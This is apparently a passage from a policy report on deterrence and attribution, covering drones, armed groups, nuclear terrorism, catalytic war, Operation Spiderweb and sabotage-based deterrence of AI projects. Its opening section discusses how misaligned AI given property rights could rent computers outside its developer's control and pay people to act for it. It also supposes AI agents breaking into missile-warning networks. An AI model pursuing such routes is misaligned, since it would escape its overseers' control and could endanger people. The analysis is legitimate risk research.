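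Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting such AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI could then trade a cancer cure, for example, for computing time to use for its own goals. Each trade would benefit both sides, and an attack would end all future trade. If trade raised each side's payoff from peace by 2,500, from 3,000 to 5,500, peace would be worth more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. An AI with valuable contracts would have something to lose, which deterrence by punishment requires.

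Trade still requires trust. With those payoffs, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking (1,000) than by staying peaceful (0). The payoffs are also assumptions, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, and other games might describe the situation better. The proposal also depends on people having something the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could remain true long after AI systems surpass people at every task, because an AI might still gain by concentrating on what it does best and leaving some work to people. An AI strong enough to take what it wanted at little risk would not have this reason to trade, and their model excludes such systems.

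Giving an AI property rights to restrain it could also make it more able to act independently. With money, it could rent computers outside its developer's control and pay people to act for it, which would bring it closer to meeting the conditions on resources and on surviving without its operator. It is also unclear who would own the property if the AI copied itself, or whether a court could punish one copy in a way that mattered to the others. Salib and Goldstein say that banning the building of dangerous, misaligned systems until alignment improves might be wise if it were feasible, but they see many political and practical barriers.

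## Threats of retaliation against many or unidentified attackers

Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have something to lose, so that threats can deter them. Governments, armed groups and most individuals already have something to lose. Whether a threat of retaliation deters them depends on how much they could lose and whether the victim can identify the attacker.

For an attack that is certain to succeed, the condition for deterrence, *r* × *C* > *s* × *G*, simplifies to

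*r* × *C* > *G*.

Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack. A state that would lose 100 from retaliation holds back if the chance of retaliation is above 10 per cent, while an armed group that would lose 15 holds back only if the chance is above about 67 per cent. If the group has less than 10 to lose, even certain retaliation won't deter it.

To punish an attacker, the victim has to identify it and then act. If the chance of each is 80 per cent, the chance of both, *r*, is 64 per cent, which is slightly too low to deter the group. Governments often don't respond with force. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, note that the United States retaliated militarily only three times for about 2,400 terrorist incidents against it between 1983 and 1998.

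If a government has a 30 per cent chance of striking the group even when the group does nothing, the group will hold back only if attacking would raise that chance to about 97 per cent. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore treat deterrence as a bargain, in which the government threatens the group but also offers to leave it alone if it complies. A government that is already trying to destroy the group can't easily make that offer.

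### How five kinds of attacker compare

The table gives rough judgements for each term of the condition, with *r* split into identification and punishment.

| Attacker | Gain | Identification | Punishment once identified | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed state | Sometimes large, but often available by other means | Near certain for missiles, much less so for sabotage | Likely after a major attack, though its own weapons may restrain the victim | Cities, army, government |
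| State-sponsored militia | Local power, favour with its sponsor | Likely for the militia, harder for the sponsor's orders | Likely for the militia, less so for the sponsor | Territory, fighters, supplies |
| Terrorist organisation | Publicity, recruits, concessions | Likely after mass killing, much less so after small attacks | Often under way already | Leaders, money, refuges, its cause |
| Lone attacker | Revenge, attention | Likely if present at the scene | Near certain after an arrest | Life or liberty |
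| Suicidal attacker | The act itself, or a cause | Likely, but too late | Impossible if the attacker dies | Only what outlives the attacker |

Threats meant to deter a militia can target the militia itself or its sponsor. The sponsor usually has more to lose, but punishing it stops the militia only if the militia still needs supplies from the sponsor.

Drones may move some people from the bottom row of the table to the one above. Someone who launches a drone from a few kilometres away can survive the attack, unlike a suicide bomber, so people who are unwilling to die could also carry out attacks. These people have more to lose, so a threat could deter many of them if they expected the police to find them.

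### When there are several suspects

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), shows that one attacker's actions affect how well threats deter the others. The model was a response to cyberattacks, but it applies whenever a victim has several suspects. The model has five steps.

1. At most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to attack. It knows what it would gain, but the defender does not.
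2. The defender sees a signal, such as the style of some malicious code. The signal may be a false alarm, may point to the wrong attacker, or may fail to show that an attack took place.
3. The defender combines the signal with its beliefs about how often each suspect attacks, and works out how likely each one is to be guilty.
4. It retaliates against a suspect if the benefit of punishing a guilty one outweighs the risk of hitting an innocent one.
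5. Each attacker foresees all this. It attacks if its gain is greater than the cost of retaliation multiplied by the *increase* in its chance of suffering it. (The increase is what counts because a false alarm could bring retaliation on a suspect that had done nothing.)

When one suspect attacks more often, others can become safer from retaliation. For example, groups A and B attack equally often, and a certain kind of wreckage turns up after 60 per cent of B's attacks and 20 per cent of A's. When the victim finds this wreckage, the probability that B is guilty is 75 per cent. If A then begins to attack three times as often, the wreckage comes from each group equally often, and the probability that B is guilty falls to 50 per cent. A victim that retaliates only when it is at least 70 per cent sure would have punished B before but no longer does. B can now attack more safely, although the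 evidence is as good as before. If B then attacks more often, A becomes less suspect in turn.

Baliga and colleagues prove that the model always settles at a single level of aggression for each attacker rather than spiraling endlessly. Suspicion depends on how often the suspects attack relative to one another, so if all of them doubled their attacks, each would be as suspect as before and would face no less retaliation. Aggression can still settle at a high level. An attacker whose gain outweighs even certain punishment will always attack, and its attacks make every other suspect harder to deter. A few groups that don't care about retaliation could therefore make threats less effective against the rest.

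Any one piece of evidence is also less conclusive when there are more suspects. Suppose that *N* suspects are equally likely to attack, and that a piece of evidence is 20 times as likely to appear if the suspect it points to is guilty as if another suspect is. The chance that it points to the right suspect is then 20 / (*N* + 19).

| Suspects | Chance that the evidence points to the right one |
|---|---|
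| 2 | 95% |
| 9 | 71% |
| 50 | 29% |
| 469 | 4% |

The last row uses ACLED's count of armed groups that have used drones, but no real investigation would start with all of them. Someone investigating an attack in Mali can ignore Mexican cartels. Investigators can also look for more evidence. Even with 469 equally likely suspects, having three independent pieces of evidence of this strength instead of one would raise the chance that the suspect is guilty from 4 to 94 per cent. More suspects therefore mean more work and time, but they don't make attribution impossible.

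### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Better attribution usually helps the defender. In the model, the frequency of attacks falls or stays the same when the defender has fewer false alarms or detects more attacks that it can attribute. But Baliga and colleagues find two kinds of improvement that can backfire.

Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the defender can't tell who made them. In one example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure of the culprit. At first it misses a third of Israel's attacks. It then learns to detect these, but they look like Saudi ones. Iran can no longer be sure enough to punish apparent Saudi attacks, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. Because some Saudi attacks look Israeli, Iran also becomes less sure about apparent Israeli attacks. It ends up never retaliating, and both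 countries attack whenever they can.

A country can also weaken deterrence by looking for too much certainty. In a second example, American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses. When they find it, they know North Korea attacked. When they don't, they start to suspect a false alarm, and the United States retaliates half as often as before. North Korea then attacks at a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter. Both examples use invented numbers, so they show that these effects are possible but not how common they are.

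Attackers also try to look like someone else. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence routed a cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. In the model, attackers are most tempted to imitate aggressive suspects whose attacks are easy to recognise. Victims can also blame the wrong party when the attacker isn't trying to frame anyone. In 1998 American investigators blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

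Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender does better if it can commit to more retaliation than it would later want to carry out. But it should not commit to more retaliation after every signal, and may need to retaliate less when the evidence is very ambiguous. It should also focus on the suspects most likely to be influenced by threats, who may not be the most aggressive. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always retaliated against Russia and China first, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

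This advice is harder to apply to armed groups than to states. In the model, hitting an innocent suspect harms the defender by a fixed amount. In a civil war, bombing the wrong village can turn its people into recruits, so mistaken retaliation may create new attackers. The model also assumes that a defender who is sure of the culprit will gain from retaliating, which the attack on Abqaiq gives reason to doubt.

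### Abqaiq and the drones over Europe

On 14 September 2019, drones and missiles hit the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq and a second site, temporarily stopping about half of the country's oil production. The Houthis claimed responsibility within hours, and the United States blamed Iran the same day. Four days later, Saudi officials displayed wreckage from 18 drones and seven cruise missiles and said the attack had come from the north, whereas Yemen is to the south. Britain, France and Germany declared Iran responsible on 23 September. In a report that became public in January 2020, United Nations experts on Yemen concluded that the Houthis had not launched the attack, partly because the weapons lacked the range to have come from territory they held.

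Several governments agreed on a culprit within nine days, and independent experts rejected the false claim within about four months. The wreckage helped because the weapons had distinctive designs that few countries could have built. But Saudi Arabia did not publicly establish the launch site, nobody published an order from Tehran, and Iran denied involvement.

In this case the attacker was likely to be identified, but the punishment was mild. The United States imposed sanctions on Iran's central bank and sent more troops to Saudi Arabia, but did not openly strike Iran. American officials later told Reuters about a secret cyber operation. Iran was already under heavy American sanctions, so the new ones probably did little additional harm. Nobody was reported killed in the attack, and a war in the Gulf could have done far more harm to the United States and Saudi Arabia than the attack had.

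Attribution was even faster when about 20 drones entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025. Polish and allied forces had tracked them on radar during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, and people found wreckage across eastern and central Poland within a day. Poland immediately blamed Russia. Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland, so the dispute was about intent. NATO responded to the incursion by strengthening its air defences in the east.

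The drones reported over airports and bases further west were much harder to trace. Copenhagen airport closed for almost four hours on the evening of 22 September 2025, and within days drones were also reported at other Danish airports and an air base. Danish police described the operator as capable, and the prime minister said she could not rule out Russia, which denied involvement. French forces boarded a tanker that had been near Denmark at the time, but the authorities published no evidence that any drone had taken off from it. By the end of the year, Denmark had not publicly identified who was responsible. In Belgium, drones reportedly flew over the Kleine-Brogel air base, which is thought to store American nuclear weapons, on several nights around the start of November. The defence minister suspected spying but would not say by whom.

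It is unclear how many of these incidents involved drones. In some of them, people mistook ordinary aircraft and stars for drones, so governments faced false alarms as well as unknown culprits. Governments also risk accusing the wrong person. After drone reports closed Gatwick airport in 2018, police arrested a local couple who were not involved and later paid them £200,000. The police ended the investigation after nine months without a suspect.

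The difference between these cases comes mostly from the evidence available, not the investigators' skill. At Abqaiq and in Poland, long-range weapons crossed monitored airspace and left wreckage. A small drone can take off a few kilometres from an airport and fly home without leaving any. Police can sometimes find the pilot by tracing the radio signal that controls the drone, but a drone that flies itself doesn't need that signal. Autonomy could therefore make attribution harder in the cases where it is already hardest. But the European incidents killed nobody, whereas an attack that killed hundreds of people would leave wreckage and prompt a far larger investigation.

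### How threats can work against armed groups

Trager and Zagorcheva argue that many armed groups can be deterred even though their members are hard to find and often willing to die. A group includes financiers, suppliers, recruiters and leaders as well as bombers, and some of these people have more ordinary things to lose. A rich donor, for example, may support the cause but not want to risk prison for it.

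Threats can also work better early in a plot, when success is still uncertain. If an attack would be worth 10 to its planners but they have only a 20 per cent chance of carrying it out, its expected value is 2. Planners who would lose 15 if punished are then deterred when the chance of punishment is above 13 per cent. Just before an attack that is certain to succeed, that chance would have to be above 67 per cent. But early preparations are also the hardest to detect, because buying drone parts or downloading an AI model looks the same whether or not the person is planning an attack.

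Trager and Zagorcheva suggest threatening the political aims of groups that value those aims above their lives. A government can make the aims harder to achieve without finding any members, for example by giving money and weapons to the group's opponents. Most armed groups care more about their own region than about distant countries, so an outside power can offer to stay out of the local conflict if the group leaves that power's citizens alone or refuses to help its worst enemies.

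The main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, an insurgency in the southern Philippines. The Philippine and American governments accommodated some of its political goals on the condition that it not cooperate with al-Qaeda or Jemaah Islamiyah, a jihadist group in South-East Asia. Trager and Zagorcheva add that such groups might even provide intelligence on al-Qaeda members. Later events are consistent with their view. The Front signed a peace agreement in 2014, and its leader became head of a new autonomous region in 2019.

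A government could use this kind of bargain to limit the spread of drone skills by threatening to intervene against any group that trains others. Fighters from the FLA and the Houthis have reportedly passed techniques to jihadist groups. Indiscriminate force may instead encourage such training, because groups under attack from the same enemy have a strong reason to help one another.

Israel and Hezbollah reached a partial bargain in 1996. Israel had bombarded southern Lebanon, 400,000 Lebanese had fled north, and Hezbollah was still firing rockets into Israel. The United States brokered an agreement in which Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel and Israel promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. Hezbollah kept fighting Israeli soldiers in Lebanon. Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the agreement had generally limited the conflict up to the time they wrote.

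War broke out months after their article appeared, when Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in July 2006. Its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that he would not have ordered the operation if he had known it would lead to such a war. After the war, the border was fairly quiet until October 2023. Evidently, a group with territory and supporters can take potential losses into account and still misjudge them badly.

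The same approach might limit what groups do with drones. A government may be unable to stop an insurgency from using them against soldiers, but it might deter attacks on airports or crowds by reserving its harshest response for those. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) makes a similar argument about states, that specific uses of AI in particular situations may be easier to deter than military AI in general. The drawback is that the government tolerates some attacks, and other groups may demand the same treatment.

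Deterrence is harder when several groups attack at once, because a government may not have the resources to retaliate against them all, and the groups know it. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that the government threaten to concentrate on whichever group proves most dangerous, so that each tries to be less violent than the others. This uses limited resources well, but it requires the government to know which group carried out each attack. Otherwise, a group can avoid being judged the most dangerous by making its attacks look like a rival's, as in the model of Baliga and colleagues.

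Such bargains cannot work with a group that will take any risk and wants exactly what the state most wants to avoid, because the state has nothing to offer it. Trager and Zagorcheva thought that, for the United States, only parts of al-Qaeda fit this description. They also warned that such a group may appear to be deterred while it prepares a larger attack.

### Why states would not give terrorists a nuclear weapon

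A terrorist group that wanted a nuclear weapon would almost certainly need a state to supply the weapon or its material, and a state can be threatened with retaliation. Lieber and Press (2013) argue in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* that this threat is effective. A government that didn't fear retaliation could attack directly. Giving the bomb to terrorists makes sense only if the government expects to stay anonymous, and Lieber and Press think it would be identified.

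Nobody has carried out a nuclear terrorist attack, so Lieber and Press studied ordinary ones. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* puts their dataset at more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008. Researchers could name the attacker in only 40 to 45 per cent of cases overall, according to Leah (2013) in *Article Review 25*. The rate rose with the number of deaths. It was about 40 per cent for attacks that killed at most four people, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2013), and 73 per cent for the deadliest category, which begins at 100 deaths according to Lieber and Press's summary of the research, *The Sham of All Fears* (2013). For attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally, the rate was 97 per cent, or 36 out of 37.

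Investigators would then have to trace the group to its sponsor. A government would entrust a nuclear weapon only to a group it had worked with for years, and most state-sponsored groups have only one or two sponsors. Lieber and Press counted Pakistan as the only sponsor of terrorism that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. The United States put North Korea, which also has nuclear weapons, back on its list of sponsors in 2017. With so few suspects, even modest evidence would greatly help investigators identify the sponsor.

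The argument is convincing for deliberate transfers, although the figure of 97 per cent comes from a small sample of 37 attacks. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 86 per cent, which is still far above the 10 per cent needed to deter the state in the example. A reader of the summary asked how many attributions depended on the group's own admission, which a group protecting its sponsor would not make. Press had pointed out that American officials firmly attributed the attacks of 11 September 2001 to al-Qaeda well before it claimed them.

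Another reader suggested that a government might blame a rogue part of its own security services. Press replied by imagining an Iranian official proposing this plan to the supreme leader, and predicted that the official would be hanged. He accepted that a rogue commander might get a bomb if a government collapsed, but threats against the government can do little to prevent such theft or chaos. Leah makes a related point about renegades such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose network sold nuclear technology abroad.

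In the Belfer Center policy brief *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press want American officials to stop complaining in public about the limits of nuclear forensics, the tracing of a bomb from its radioactive material. They write that most attributions come from intercepted calls, informants and tips from allies, and that playing down these abilities weakens deterrence. A model in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) gives some support to the idea that such messages matter, because in some of its outcomes a defender with imperfect attribution deters an attacker by signalling that it can retaliate.

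### Drones and software without a sponsor

Sponsor liability works for nuclear weapons because the material is scarce, the suppliers are few and the harm would be so great that the victim would almost certainly retaliate. Drones supplied by a state only partly meet these conditions. Outsiders often know who the supplier is, as with Iran and the Houthis. But the response to a sponsor usually depends on the scale of the attack, as Trager and Zagorcheva point out, and most drone attacks kill few people. A government can therefore expect to supply small drones for years without provoking a war, though it would take a much greater risk by supplying weapons for a massacre.

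Leah observes that ordinary terrorists get their equipment from many sources, and asks how states could be deterred from supplying arms other than nuclear ones. An attacker who uses a consumer drone may have no state supplier. Investigators might trace a serial number to a shop, but an attacker can pay cash, buy second-hand or build a drone from parts. The manufacturer has sold the same model to many thousands of farmers, photographers and hobbyists. Threatening to retaliate against the manufacturer's home government for one buyer's attack would be neither fair nor credible.

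Released AI is even harder to trace. If investigators recovered a chip and recognised the model on it, they would know only that the attacker had one of many identical copies. An attacker who used the model only for planning might leave no trace of it at the scene. In the student commentary *Leveling the Battlefield*, Tran (2024) similarly warns that decentralised AI development complicates attribution and accountability.

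As with AI agents, a government could threaten the developer instead of the attackers. The developer is easy to identify if it published the model under its own name. Lonergan notes that the target of deterrence may be a private firm rather than a hostile government. Fines or lawsuits could well make a company more careful about what it releases, but they wouldn't deter users from attacking, since the company doesn't decide what its users do.

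Liability may have more effect on theft. Leah cites the political scientist Graham Allison, who asked in 2008 whether leaders would guard their nuclear weapons better if they expected to be held responsible for stolen ones. The same threat could give AI companies and their host governments a stronger reason to protect unreleased models. It would work only if investigators could tell whose model an attacker had used, which may be possible for a distinctive unreleased model but is far from certain.

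After a biological attack, investigators might not know for years whether there was a sponsor. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. Some officials first suspected Iraq, and the investigation then focused for years on an American scientist who turned out to be innocent. The FBI did not publicly identify Bruce Ivins as the attacker until 2008, almost seven years after the letters and days after he had killed himself. It had traced the spores to a flask in his US Army laboratory, so there was no foreign government to punish.

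## Effects on deterrence between nuclear-armed states

Nuclear-armed states can usually identify one another after a major attack, and all of them have cities to lose. Cheap drones and released AI do not change that. But a smaller actor might provoke two nuclear powers into fighting each other, or damage the forces they need to retaliate. AI could also change what governments do in a crisis by leaving them less time to decide or helping one find another's hidden missiles.

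### Catalytic war

In a catalytic war, a third party provokes a war between two nuclear powers. According to Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, the main fear about catalytic war during the Cold War was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start one between the United States and the Soviet Union. No catalytic nuclear war has happened.

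In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling complained that novelists had thought more explicitly than analysts about how an ambiguous attack could start a nuclear war. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, Albania bombs Naples, an unknown attacker bombs Tel Aviv, and the Americans retaliate against Russia after Egypt bombs Washington. Schelling argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." The important question is why a leader who sees an ambiguous attack would decide to strike at once instead of waiting for better evidence.

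His reasoning fits in a short formula. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival is about to launch a nuclear attack. It would lose *L* if the rival struck first and *F* if it struck first itself. If waiting costs nothing when no attack is coming, striking first looks better only when

*q* × *L* > *F*.

If striking first would cut the government's losses from 100 to 60, it has a reason to strike once *q* passes 60 per cent. If the rival could hit back with missiles that survived, striking first might cut the losses only to 95, and *q* would have to pass 95 per cent. Forces that can survive an attack therefore make a provocation less dangerous. They also give their owner time to check what happened, and a rival who knows this has less reason to panic.

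Schelling distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. Keeping bombers in the air may cause more crashes, such as the one near Thule in 1968, but it lets a government wait before responding to an unclear radar signal.

### How a drone or an AI agent could provoke a war

*‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) argues that provoking a nuclear war between states is becoming a more plausible option for a non-state group than getting its own nuclear weapon. In one of the paper's fictional scenarios, a hidden group convinces each of two states that the other has attacked its computers. Another involves a faked video of generals planning a first strike.

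A drone version might begin with an unclaimed attack on a country's bombers during a crisis with another nuclear power. In a cyber version, AI agents might break into a missile-warning network. They might not reveal who sent them, or no one might have sent them, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. A leader who believes missiles are on the way may have only minutes to decide how to respond.

The table separates the steps that have some precedent from those that are conjecture.

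| Step | Closest precedent | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| A third party attacks or deceives a nuclear-armed state | Terrorist attacks in India; a fake news story that Pakistan's defence minister believed | A non-state drone or AI attack that disables nuclear forces or warning systems |
| The victim blames a rival nuclear power | India blamed Pakistan in 2019 and 2025 | A forgery that survives checking in a nuclear crisis |
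| The victim retaliates with force | Indian air strikes on Pakistan in both years | Force against a rival with no connection to the attack |
| One side uses nuclear weapons | None | The whole step |

In 2016, a fake story on a site called AWD News claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious, and the exchange ended there.

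The fighting between India and Pakistan is much better evidence. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, and India bombed a site inside Pakistan 12 days later. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in Kashmir. India struck Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries attacked each other with missiles, aircraft and drones until a ceasefire on 10 May.

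The attackers did not need a forgery or advanced technology in either case. India already believed that Pakistan sponsored such groups. Small groups could therefore start a fight between nuclear powers without capable AI, at least where the two sides already distrusted each other. AI might let them do the same between countries with less reason to suspect each other, but nobody has shown that it can.

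Both crises also ended without nuclear use, though two cases are too few to estimate how likely such a crisis is to escalate to nuclear use. Leaders and officials have often looked for a second source before acting on a warning. During the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, the United States did not launch in response to a false report of a missile heading for Tampa.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

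On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russia's long-range bombers on the ground in Operation Spiderweb. The SBU used 117 drones against at least four air bases, according to Reuters' *Satellite imagery shows Ukraine attack destroyed and damaged Russian bombers* (2025). The bombers can carry nuclear weapons, but Russia had been using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine.

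Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. The head of the SBU claimed that these were 34 per cent of Russia's strategic cruise missile carriers (OSW, *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation*). Independent estimates are much lower. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, put the likely losses at seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four medium-range Tu-22M3s and one cargo plane. American officials thought the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed ten or 11 (bne IntelliNews, *Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*, 2025). The highest independent count, in The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb*, was 15 aircraft confirmed by satellite imagery and up to 23 from drone footage.

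The attack hardly affected Russia's ability to retaliate against a nuclear strike. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, notes that heavy bombers make up only 12 to 13 per cent of Russia's nuclear delivery vehicles, and the rest are land-based and submarine missiles. Russia lost seven of its roughly 65 heavy bombers, which is about a tenth of its bombers but only a little over 1 per cent of its delivery vehicles. It will still be slow to replace them, because it no longer makes the Tu-95MS and, by Starchak's estimate, produces one new strategic bomber a year.

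Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Its defence ministry admitted damage to several aircraft but played down the attack, and Russia's restrained retaliation dismayed Russian military bloggers, according to EurAsian Times' *Nuclear Attack On Ukraine*. Keith Kellogg, the US envoy for Ukraine and Russia, had warned that risk levels were "going way up" because nobody knew how a country would respond to an attack on its nuclear forces, according to Oman Observer's *Ukraine attack on Russian bombers risks escalation* (2025).

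The attack showed that small, cheap drones can destroy nuclear bombers far from any front line. An analyst quoted in Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* compared a $500 drone with a bomber worth tens of millions of dollars, but that comparison leaves out most of the cost of the operation. A state intelligence service spent a year and a half preparing it, so the attack is weak evidence that an armed group could do the same. It is also unclear whether the drones were autonomous weapons. OSW describes AI-based guidance, but Ukrainian operatives chose the targets and launched the drones remotely.

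Part of the weakness was specific to Russia, which had discussed building shelters for its bombers since 2022 but still kept the bombers in the open. Other countries also park bombers outside. The day after the attack, General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, asked what the United States would do if it were attacked the same way. Submarines in port are also exposed. Submarines at sea and road-mobile missile launchers are much harder for a small drone to reach, because the attacker first has to find them.

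### Why the nuclear threat did not deter Ukraine

Seven months before the attack, Russia had revised its nuclear doctrine. The new text allows a nuclear response to a large-scale launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across the Russian border, according to USCC's *The Kremlin’s nuclear rhetoric fails to work*. Stanford FSI points out that Russia had also long maintained that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. Ukraine attacked those forces despite the warning.

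Starchak thinks the doctrine is aimed at the United States. By using the bombers in a conventional war, Russia had made them conventional weapons, so Ukraine could treat them as legitimate targets. There were also technical grounds for not applying the doctrine. The drones took off inside Russia, so they never crossed the border in a wave, and they left the great majority of Russia's missiles untouched.

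The earlier condition for deterrence, *r* × *C* > *G*, also helps to explain Ukraine's decision. Nuclear retaliation could have done enormous harm (*C*), but its probability (*r*) was very low, because a nuclear strike could have brought other countries into the war and lost Russia the support of China and India. Conventional retaliation added little to Ukraine's losses, because Russia was already bombing its cities and, by Ukraine's count, had launched 472 drones the night before the attack.

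Countries without nuclear weapons have attacked nuclear powers. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, in 1982. Attacks by such countries on the nuclear forces themselves were much rarer. In 2024 Ukraine also hit a Russian radar that watches for incoming ballistic missiles, according to News Central TV's *US Envoy*. Damage to such a radar could be more dangerous than the loss of a few bombers, because a government that can't see whether missiles are coming may overestimate *q*.

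Ukraine claimed responsibility for Spiderweb at once and was openly at war with Russia, so Russia had no reason to suspect an American first strike. Starchak asks how a government would identify the organiser of such an attack if nobody claimed it. This problem would be far more serious during a crisis between Russia and the United States.

### Speed and uncertainty about autonomous weapons

*When Speed Kills*, a 2019 article by the American political scientist Michael Horowitz, argues that autonomous weapons might make waiting more dangerous even without a third party. Machines can react faster than people, so a government may fear that it would lose a battle before its commanders understood what was happening. That fear gives it a reason to strike first or to hand more decisions to its own machines. In the formula, a faster war lowers *F* relative to *L*. If striking first used to cut losses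 from 100 to 90 and now cuts them to 50, the government has reason to strike first when it is only 50 per cent sure of an attack, instead of 90 per cent.

Horowitz was also concerned about uncertainty over what an opponent's weapons can do. Governments can count missiles and ships by satellite, but they can't see what the software on them can do, and a remotely operated drone may look exactly like an autonomous one. A government that can't judge its opponent's weapons may assume the worst and build more of its own. In a crisis, it may also mistake a machine's error for a deliberate attack, which raises *q*.

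*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) extended this line of thought to wars that begin with conventional weapons and become nuclear without either side intending it. SIPRI (2025) likewise warns that military AI may affect nuclear risk even when it has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Just over half of the nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they will keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This promise helps, but it doesn't resolve Horowitz's concern, because a human leader could still be reacting to a very fast conventional battle.

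Autonomy could also help a government wait. War on the Rocks published the counterargument that long-endurance uncrewed submarines and aircraft might better survive an enemy's countermeasures, which would strengthen second-strike forces and reduce the fear of losing them. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* raises the same concern as Horowitz, that fear of a quick defeat encourages hasty responses, but adds that AI could improve leaders' understanding of a situation.

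AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more sceptical, arguing that armed forces are adopting AI quickly but not for nuclear decisions. Authoritarian leaders have another reason to keep AI out of these decisions, since they dislike delegating such power to anyone. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch.

The war in Ukraine gives Horowitz's argument little support so far. Both sides have used millions of drones, and the front has moved slowly for years. But most of those drones have had human pilots, and the two armies were already at war, so the fighting does not test how governments would behave in a crisis between large autonomous forces. Uncertainty may also make governments more cautious, because a state that doesn't know how well its opponent's weapons work can't be confident of winning quickly. Horowitz's mechanism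 is most dangerous when a government is fairly sure that the first strike will decide the war and is unsure only which side will launch it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want states to use deterrence against the development of AI itself. They argue that a state trying to dominate the world through AI could succeed and dictate terms to its rivals, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, so its rivals will threaten to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

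They set out a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. spying on AI developers;
2. covert sabotage, such as making training runs fail;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants;
4. physical attacks on the same targets;
5. wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

A state could try to protect its data centres by building them deep underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would make construction take three to five times as long, and a rival could sabotage the site before it opened. They want governments to agree not to build underground data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They also suggest placing data centres far from cities and explaining the escalation ladder to rivals in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a larger war.

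"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that MAIM is unlikely to restrain terrorists, because it requires rational actors and terrorists are too unpredictable for a strategy that works by influencing intentions. For them, the paper relies on nonproliferation, meaning the controls on chips, model weights and access that Toner criticised. MAIM would therefore affect the smaller actors in this report's main argument only by delaying the most capable models that they might later copy.

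### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

In a March 2025 RAND commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison between mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and mutual assured destruction. One important difference is that nuclear weapons deter by punishment, while MAIM works mainly by denial. Denial has to be very reliable when the prize is large. Suppose a government values AI dominance at 1,000 and would lose 20 if rivals wrecked its project. It will hold back only if sabotage has more than a 98 per cent chance of success. Less reliable sabotage might still delay the project, but it would not deter the government from trying.

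Secret sabotage also fails as a threat if the developer blames a software bug. Hendrycks and colleagues see it as an advantage that training runs often go wrong anyway, because this hides an attack. But they also say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, which would require governments to reveal at least some of what they can do.

MAIM also has no threshold as obvious as a nuclear explosion, because AI research becomes automated gradually. The clearest candidate in *Superintelligence Strategy* is fully autonomous AI research, in which thousands of copies of a model design their successors. Rival governments might still disagree about whether a company with a few human supervisors has crossed that line. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves include both defining thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the "wicked problems" of AI, which have no final technical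 solution.

Later in 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that states using this strategy could miss a breakthrough in method, because it may not show up in the things outsiders can watch, such as chips and data centres. False alarms are also likely. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a bid for dominance, and spies correctly identify 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and 90 per cent of the harmless ones. Only about 32 per cent of the projects they flagged would be dangerous, so a government that attacked after every alarm would mostly hit ordinary businesses.

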